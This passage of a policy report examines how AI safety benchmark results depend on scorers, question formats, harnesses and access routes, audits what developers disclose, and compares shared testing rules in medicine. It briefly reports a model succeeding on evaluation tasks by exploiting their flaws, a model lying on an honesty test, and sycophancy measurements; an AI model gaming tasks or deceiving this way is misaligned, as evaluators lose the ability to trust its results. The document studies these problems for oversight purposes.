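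They paired each of the five prompt sets with each of the five scorers, making 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models on all of them. Four were standard chat models, three had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and six were fine-tuned versions, some for fields such as finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer.

All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree. The table shows how the scorers judged the answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

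| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question to some degree | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12% |

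Over the whole experiment, changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in a model's unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05), so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

Rankings were stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions depending on the combination, and a medical model moved across six. An official could use most of these benchmarks to find the worst model, but not to choose between two average ones.

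Agreement also varied with the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but much less so on political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how people use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some penalized any substantial explanation, while others penalized only step-by-step help.

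These results support requiring a fixed scoring method. A developer that can choose its scorer could report that 12% or 97% of the same answers were unsafe, and either figure would come from a published method. A rule that fixed only the prompts would leave open what seems to be the larger source of variation, the scoring.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that the choice of benchmark matters less than whether the developer reports the details, calibrates the judge and limits its claims to what the test measures. They would have developers publish the judge, its instructions and the threshold, and show whether the conclusion holds with a different scorer. Standards bodies would set minimum expectations for evidence, which "would not require mandating a single benchmark or judge".

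The ForbiddenQuestions scorer shows why they are cautious. Its judge, the small model ChatGLM2-6B, labels nearly every answer unsafe, so the scorer doesn't distinguish between current models. A law that had mandated this scorer would be enforcing a saturated test. It is also unclear which scorer should replace it. JailbreakBench's was the most consistent across prompts, but its strict threshold for labeling an answer unsafe lets a harmful answer pass if the details are vague.

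A rule could accommodate both views. Rescoring stored answers costs little, so developers could keep every answer and score it with two or three named judges. An agency would replace any judge whose scores no longer distinguished between models.

### Question format and scaffolding

The form of a question can matter as much as the scorer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. On questions that tempt a model to flatter the user by agreeing, the models resisted 34% of the time with the list and 53% without it. Removing the list also raised the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94% to 99%, and lowered the score on MMLU from 85% to 76%.

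The top model also differed between formats. GPT-5.2 resisted flattery best in multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in free answers. Gringras scored multiple choice by extracting the chosen option and free answers with an AI judge, so the gaps between formats combine the effects of format and scoring.

In the main experiment, which Gringras registered in advance, six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Most of those copies didn't receive the answer options, so the scaffold had partly changed the format of the test.

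The effect on individual models often differed widely from the average. On the same flattery questions, the third scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no single correction could fix both scores. Gringras built the experiment mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also tested, but the average drop was still 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

Gringras concludes that developers should test a model in each configuration they deploy. This complicates codification, because no rule-maker can list every scaffold companies will build.

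### Website, API and search

A single product can give different results depending on how the tester accesses it. Most testers use the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, while most of the public uses a website or app. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search on and off. The study ran 401 questions three times under each of the four conditions, for 4,812 responses within one week.

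| Share of correct answers | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy everywhere, by up to 8 points. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, it also reversed the order of the API and the website, putting the website ahead. The gaps between the two on BBQ were small enough that they could be due to chance. In the least consistent condition, 21% of questions got different answers across three identical runs. The model refused only four questions, three of them in just one of the three runs.

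The study covers one model from one company, and the effects are small compared with those of changing the scorer. Still, a rule that requires developers to "test the model" leaves all of these choices open. A more exact rule could go out of date as the product changes. For example, if lawmakers had specified the test before chatbots could search the web, the test would not have included search.

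These spreads can replace some of the invented numbers in the break-even example, in which a fixed test loses half a point of accuracy a month. If five scorers' results have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, a developer that picks the lowest understates its unsafe rate by about 18 points, an error the fixed test would take three years to reach. Choosing between two question formats that differ by 5 to 20 points shifts the score by half the gap, which is as much accuracy as the fixed test loses in 5 to 20 months. Choosing between the API and the website without search shifts the score by less than the fixed test loses in three months.

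None of these results come from testing a dangerous ability such as growing a virus. The five scorers also define harm differently, whereas the formula assumes equally valid measurements. Still, the comparison suggests that rule-makers should settle the scoring and question format before the means of access.

### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer also decides whether to test a model before or after adding its safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit FAR.AI used four models from 2024 to show how much readers can miss if they see only one of the two results. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. They had no access to versions without safeguards, but the released models almost never refused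 these questions.

To test the safeguards, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge scores alone would lead a reader to think o1 and GPT-4o equally worrying, while the compliance rates alone would lead them to group o1 with Gemini. But o1 scored far higher on knowledge than Gemini and would be more dangerous if someone got around its safeguards.

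The exact figures deserve little weight. Of 39 requests, 10–15% is about four to six requests, too few to rank the three more cautious models. The team's summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls its cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrary. If the knowledge cut-off were 80%, all four models would pass it. The case for reporting both results doesn't depend on these numbers, and a law could require both without choosing a chemistry test.

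### A shared setup or the strongest one

In tests of dangerous abilities, using the same protocol for every model can conflict with thorough elicitation.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends different setups for different claims. To find the most a model can do, a tester should use the strongest credible harness (the tools, prompts, memory and other software around the model). To compare models, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a small set chosen in advance.

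A shared harness can understate some models' abilities more than others'. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which does better on simulated hacking exercises when the harness condenses a long session to keep the important information available. Without this feature, GPT-5.5 would look less capable than it is, while a model that needed the feature less would lose little.

The budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, has a similar effect. When AISI raised the budget in one set of hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says such a score should count as performance at that budget, not as the model's ceiling.

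OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a common harness for comparing coding agents. Rivals might reasonably object, since a company can train its models to work well with its own software. OpenAI concedes that a custom harness for each task and system would be ideal, but considers this impractical.

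METR, an independent evaluator, provides a better example of a shared setup. It estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It uses common tasks and scoring and a few standard scaffolds. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. An organization maintaining a codified test could do the same to keep the test from becoming outdated, if it had the money and could still get access to the older models.

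Shared scoring still requires judgement. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in them. Discounting those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

A law could use both setups by requiring the developer to run the evaluation once in the shared setup, for comparison, and to report any higher score that it or an outside tester had obtained another way. The shared run would set a minimum level of effort, and the reporting rule would reveal any known danger that run had missed. Both could still miss a danger that nobody had tried hard enough to find, and enforcing the reporting rule would require access to the developer's records.

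### What the experimenters could not observe

In almost all of these experiments, researchers chose the protocols themselves. They could measure how far a developer might move a score, but not whether any developer had done so to look safer. A company may use multiple choice because it is easy to grade, or test through the API because that is easy to automate.

The Arena case comes closest to showing developers using this freedom, but Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private entries, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena's operators that describes a Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and says Meta should have made this clearer. This is evidence that a large developer used the freedom the rules left it, on a leaderboard where a high rank brings publicity. To find out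 whether developers do the same with safety tests, we would have to compare the tests they ran with the results they published.

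## Audits: what developers publish when the choice is theirs

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of the safety tests they have run, so researchers studying how developers use their freedom must rely on published documents. They can check how fully a developer describes its tests, whether it mentions testing for a risk at all, and whether it discloses changes to its own rules.

A gap in these documents is evidence of selective reporting only if more innocent explanations fail. A developer may drop a test because models already get near-maximum scores on it, because it costs too much to run, or because the details would help someone make a weapon.

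### Missing details in biology reports

The most detailed examination so far concerns chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 28-item checklist for reporting such tests. Some items are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They include how many questions the test had, which version of the model was tested, what score would have been worrying and how well human experts did. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every applicable item by fully describing a bad test.

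Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write the checklist, then applied it to reports from spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

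At least one report gave some or all of the information for 16 of the 23 items. No report covered the other seven, which include an example question, a full account of elicitation and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Coverage of any single test was much lower. Counting partial coverage, Google covered at most 5 of the 19 items that applied to a test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. OpenAI covered 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of questions about biological threats.

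The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures a dangerous ability by asking models to solve problems in laboratory procedures, shows how the choice of protocol can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version in which each question has one correct answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires them to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier one had probably hidden real progress. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this isn't evidence of concealment.

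Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to excuse. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from published papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the VCT comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version. Google could have copied these scores from the papers, so neither cost nor danger explains why it left them out. The omission made the model look less alarming.

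But the same report was the only one of the three to give margins of error for the VCT. Each company included details that the others left out, which looks more like a lack of shared convention than deliberate hiding. The companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, though three reports are too few to measure a trend.

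Published results outside biology also lack detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to collect published results and applies it to about 102,000 of them, covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Usually this was the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

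Most of these results come from ordinary capability benchmarks, and some of the missing settings may be in documents that the software didn't collect. People who leave out the temperature are probably being careless rather than hiding a danger, but the omission makes scores just as hard to compare. For 98% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely check one report against another. Of the 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Reuel and colleagues.

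### Risks that some developers never mention

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has compiled a table of the dangerous-capability tests that eight companies reported for their 2025 flagship models. The table has 32 entries, one for each company and each of four kinds of risk. In 15 of them, the reviewers found no mention of a test. The counts below come from the tests named in the table.

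| Risk | Companies that mention a test | Named test that most of them share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5 of 8 | VCT, in some version (4 companies) |
| Hacking | 5 of 8 | Cybench (2 companies) |
| Automated AI research | 3 of 8 | SWE-bench Verified (2 companies, with different sets of tasks) |
| Scheming and misalignment | 4 of 8 | None |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba account for 12 of the 15 gaps, Meta for two and xAI for one. Meta's entry on biological weapons is also nearly empty, because the company said it had run tests designed by experts but did not describe their scope or method.

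Saturation can explain why a developer drops one benchmark, but not why it reports nothing about a whole category of risk. The danger of publishing cannot explain this either, because a company can say that it tested for biological weapons risk without revealing the questions. The developer therefore either did no such testing, perhaps because of the cost, or tested and did not report it. A compulsory minimum would change its behaviour in either case, so the table is better evidence that codification would set a minimum than that developers hide bad results.

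A developer that leaves something out for a good reason can say so. Google reported five tests from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and explained in a few words that it had omitted two others because of security concerns about internet access.

The institute's table is a summary and may contain mistakes. It lists Google as having compared Gemini 2.5 Pro to human experts on biology, but Reed and colleagues found that Google had not done so, though the two teams may have read different versions of the document. The companies have since released newer models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For risk assessment, three companies shared the top grade of C+ and four received an F. The grades are matters of opinion, but the gap between the most and least careful companies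 was evidently still large.

### Benchmark tables with little in common

Even the leading developers have few biology and hacking tests in common. The benchmark tables they use to advertise a model's abilities at release overlap somewhat more. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) looked at four of the top models of August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. It divided the global benchmarks into seven areas. At least three of the four models had a published score on the same benchmark in only two of those areas, general reasoning and the use of computers and the web. Only the American models had published scores in cybersecurity.

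Selective publication can mislead readers about a model's coding ability. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic published no scores for it on three other coding benchmarks that OpenAI reported. Someone who looked only at those three might think the model wasn't competitive. Agarwal and Jain say that readers can't tell from the public record whether a developer skipped a test, ran it and kept the result private, or thought it irrelevant.

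Some of the scores are evidently missing because the tests are saturated. None of the four models has a reported score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model far behind them on harder tests, scores 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500.

Developers may also abandon a benchmark because it is faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used an AI agent to inspect about 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including those cited by at least two of five recent releases. The agent found a major fault, such as a wrong answer key or missing instructions, in 26% of all tasks and 42% of safety tasks. Some of these will be false alarms. Between 41% and 58% of the agent's findings exactly matched lists of known faults, though the lists were themselves incomplete. OpenAI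 has pointed to unreliably graded tasks in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks, and has stopped using it, which a law making the benchmark compulsory would have prevented.

So the lack of overlap is poor evidence of selective reporting. But it still makes models hard to compare, however good the developers' reasons for choosing different tests. Comparison is even harder on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of frontier models rarely report results on them.

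### Is disclosure getting worse?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers collected public information, with some help from AI agents. They then discussed the scores with the companies.

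The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

The fall is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Mistral, which lost 37 points, was one of the six companies whose information the researchers had to gather themselves, so part of its fall may only mean that it stopped cooperating with the index. The rise from 37 to 58 the year before had a similar cause, since 2024 was the first year companies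 could submit information they had not already published.

Meta's loss of 29 points is harder to dismiss, because Meta was not among those six. Some companies had also stopped publishing specific information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from being near the top. If so, the audience does not punish silence enough to start the unravelling Grossman described, in which each seller discloses to avoid being taken for a worse one.

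### Models that arrived before their reports

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to provide evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* what happened when the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, asked whether Google had published any.

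A Google spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional evaluations and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the update had been running on this newer model all along.

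A week is a short delay, and Gallagher's inference may be wrong. But the spokesperson's second answer means that Google had run safety tests on the update and released it without publishing them. Outsiders learned of the tests only because someone asked twice. Neither saturation nor cost can explain this, since Google had already done the work. Google could have disclosed that it had run the tests even if some of the details were too dangerous to publish.

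xAI's delay with Grok 4 was longer. The company launched the model in July 2025, but the model card cited in the Future of Life Institute's table is dated 20 August. For about six weeks, people could use one of the most capable models of the time without a card describing its risks.

A prompt report can also reveal a dispute. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability as "High". According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied to critics that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it had no robust way to test. Critics could cite the admission because OpenAI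 had published it, but no outside body could settle the dispute before the release.

xAI had a similar problem with a pass mark of its own. In August 2025 it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company explained that this was a coding model, so the limit did not apply. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general promise to apply risk criteria, and published no account of the change.

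### Silent Revision

In *Silent Revision*, published in September, Zhu (2026) measured how common such unexplained changes are. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the safety frameworks of the 12 developers that adopted one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of the developers had since issued at least one labelled revision. Zhu compared the old and new texts of 12 revisions and traced 710 commitments through them.

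A commitment is a sentence in which the developer binds itself, however weakly, to some practice. A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

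A change counts as announced if the developer says how the commitment changed, partly announced if the developer identifies only the commitment or the group it belongs to, and silent otherwise. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. Zhu counts this change as partly announced because Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but didn't say that the discussions could now be less frequent.

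The study reports two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Of 392 material changes, the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 118/392, or 30%. These figures cover eight revisions by six developers. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The figures also exclude five Anthropic revisions because the company published a redline for each, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

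Some of the silent changes concerned evaluations. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models. The next version kept only a clause allowing outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not list the change among the 12 items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. It removed the figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts this change as partly announced.

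The rates differ by the type of commitment about evaluation.

| What the commitment concerns | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test for | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| When to test, and what crosses a threshold | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| How to test | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| Access for outside testers and auditors | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| What to publish | 42 | 69% | 29% |
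| What the developer must do about a result | 57 | 53% | 28% |

Several of these groups are small, and Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between them. Still, changes to testing methods were among the least visible, and the previous section showed that such changes can affect a score substantially.

**Direction of the changes.** Across all 12 revisions, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document, which gives the study's figure of 75%. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to 48%. The 75% also counts changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, and without those it falls to 70%.

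Some of the 230 changes may have improved commitments by dropping thresholds that had stopped making sense, which critics of codification want developers to be free to do. But developers can use the same freedom to drop thresholds that have become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers take the less charitable view. They concluded in July that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

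Zhu also found that developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. By the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were therefore about equally likely to say nothing at all about either kind of change, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely.

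Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded the 710 commitments following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. Three fresh runs of the same model later conflicted with 249 of the codes, and Zhu re-examined those too. No other person coded the texts independently, and Zhu had both written the rules and formed the hypothesis.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The disagreements largely cancelled out, so the strict rate in the sample was 52% or 55% by their coding and 58% by Zhu's. But all the coders were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies under review, and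 a mistake they shared would not show up as disagreement.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Even the lower figures are hard to explain innocently. Saturation is irrelevant to a changelog. The new framework is already public, so a list of changes can't reveal anything dangerous, and Anthropic's redlines show that making one takes little work. However, Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026, where 58 of 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to deceive. People who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual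 promises that changed.

As a remedy, Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which goes further than a legal duty to justify a revision. Such a rule would set the form of a report without prescribing the tests, so little in it could go out of date.

### Tests that no document mentions

*Silent Revision* could count unannounced changes because both versions of each framework were public. Test results have no equivalent public record. A developer that runs eight virology tests and publishes only the least worrying result can score the same on STREAM as one that ran a single test, or higher if it writes a better description. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

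Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, says it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is evidence that one of the more open companies had a motive to play down its systems' capabilities, and it suggests that the pass marks a developer sets for itself can distort its testing much as a regulator's might.

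The danger of publishing biological details is a real obstacle to openness, but developers can partly overcome it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for commercially valuable elicitation methods. The statement would show that the withheld details exist and that someone competent has read them, but it would not reveal a test that the developer had also withheld from the independent body.

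Finding those tests requires access to a company's records and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each relying less than the last on what the company chooses to say. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge the top two not yet feasible, though only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

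## Other industries: what changed when shared rules replaced self-chosen measures

Researchers in medicine, banking and American health insurance have had a second record to check published results against, which outsiders studying AI developers have lacked. In medicine, that record may be a clinical trial's registered plan. In banking, it is whether loans defaulted, and in health insurance, it is the previous year's scores from plans that stopped publishing them.

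### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width. If researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the results, luck can make a useless drug look good. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. With 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who name their main outcome in a public register beforehand can no longer pick it to suit the results.

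Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at trials from before and after this change. They used the same method to recalculate every main result from 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded between 1970 and 2012.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
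|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The later trials also hint at what would have happened without registration. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If they had been free to make that the main measure afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

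Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective treatments is unlikely to explain it. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results. Two other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so a new drug had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot establish a cause.

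In their list of trials, the share showing a benefit fell even among those whose main outcome was illness or death, from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones. The fall therefore isn't explained by the earlier trials' greater use of intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. Sixteen of the earlier trials used such a measure as their main outcome, compared with 4 of the later ones.

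The timing of registration makes its effect harder to judge. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, opened in 2000, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the register before publication, which could be years after it began. Leading medical journals didn't insist on registration before the first patient enrolled until 2005, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes. Late registration could still have stopped researchers from switching the main outcome while writing up, when the temptation is greatest, but it can't have affected how they designed the trial. Registration probably caused some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody knows how much.

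### An agreed minimum for arthritis trials

Trial registration leaves researchers free to choose what they measure, so two trials of similar drugs may still be impossible to compare. In the 1980s, American trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments measured different outcomes from European ones, and few trials asked patients how they were doing.

In 1994 the World Health Organization and an international league of rheumatology associations ratified a core outcome set, an agreed list of the minimum that every trial in a disease should measure. The list has seven items: tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, a laboratory marker of inflammation, and overall ratings by the doctor and by the patient. Trials lasting a year or more should also X-ray the joints. Researchers can also measure anything else they choose.

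Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, checked whether researchers in 350 trials had followed the list. Two of the team help run the organisation where the list originated. For trials shorter than a year, the share that measured all seven items changed as follows:

| Treatment | Published up to 1994 | Published after 1994 |
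|---|---|---|
| Drugs that slow the disease | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Drugs that relieve symptoms | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Biological drugs | no trials yet | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 (0%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The list probably doesn't explain the rise on its own. The rise began shortly after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on arthritis trials in 1996 and the European regulator followed in 1998, both drawing on the same expert bodies. A company that wants its drug approved has a strong reason to measure what the regulator asks for. Rehabilitation researchers, who mostly don't need a regulator's approval, hardly changed what they measured, though the list also suits their work less well.

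Rheumatoid arthritis is the best case for uptake of a core outcome set (an agreed list of outcomes for trials to measure), not a typical one. In *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021) found that the share of trials measuring the full list ranged from 82% for rheumatoid arthritis to zero for gout. They looked for uptake studies of 337 core outcome sets and found them for only 17. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* suggests that the regulators' endorsement helped uptake in arthritis.

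Kirkham and colleagues questioned drug researchers who had not measured every item on the list. Of the 13 who answered, 9 had not known about the list when they designed their trial. Lack of awareness would matter much less in AI, where a dozen or so companies build the most capable models and employ people to follow the rules.

The arthritis list also gives some support to the worry that a compulsory test displaces other work. From 1990 onwards, trials still measured six or seven clinical outcomes on average, even as more trials covered the full list, so researchers seem to have dropped some of their own measures to make room. That leaves less scope for picking a flattering measure, but some of the dropped ones may have been useful.

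Comparability improved less than the table suggests, because the list specifies what to measure but not how. Kirkham and colleagues accepted a wide range of instruments for each item, and researchers continued to use different ones. The study also measured only uptake, not whether selective reporting fell as a result.

The list has also been slow to change. In 2007 the organisation behind it recommended that trials measure fatigue as well, which patients consider important. Six years later, neither the American nor the European professional body had ratified the addition, and only 4 of the 19 sampled trials published since 2007 had reported fatigue. Researchers were free to measure more than the list included, but a minimum can evidently still become outdated in practice.

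### Registers need someone to check them

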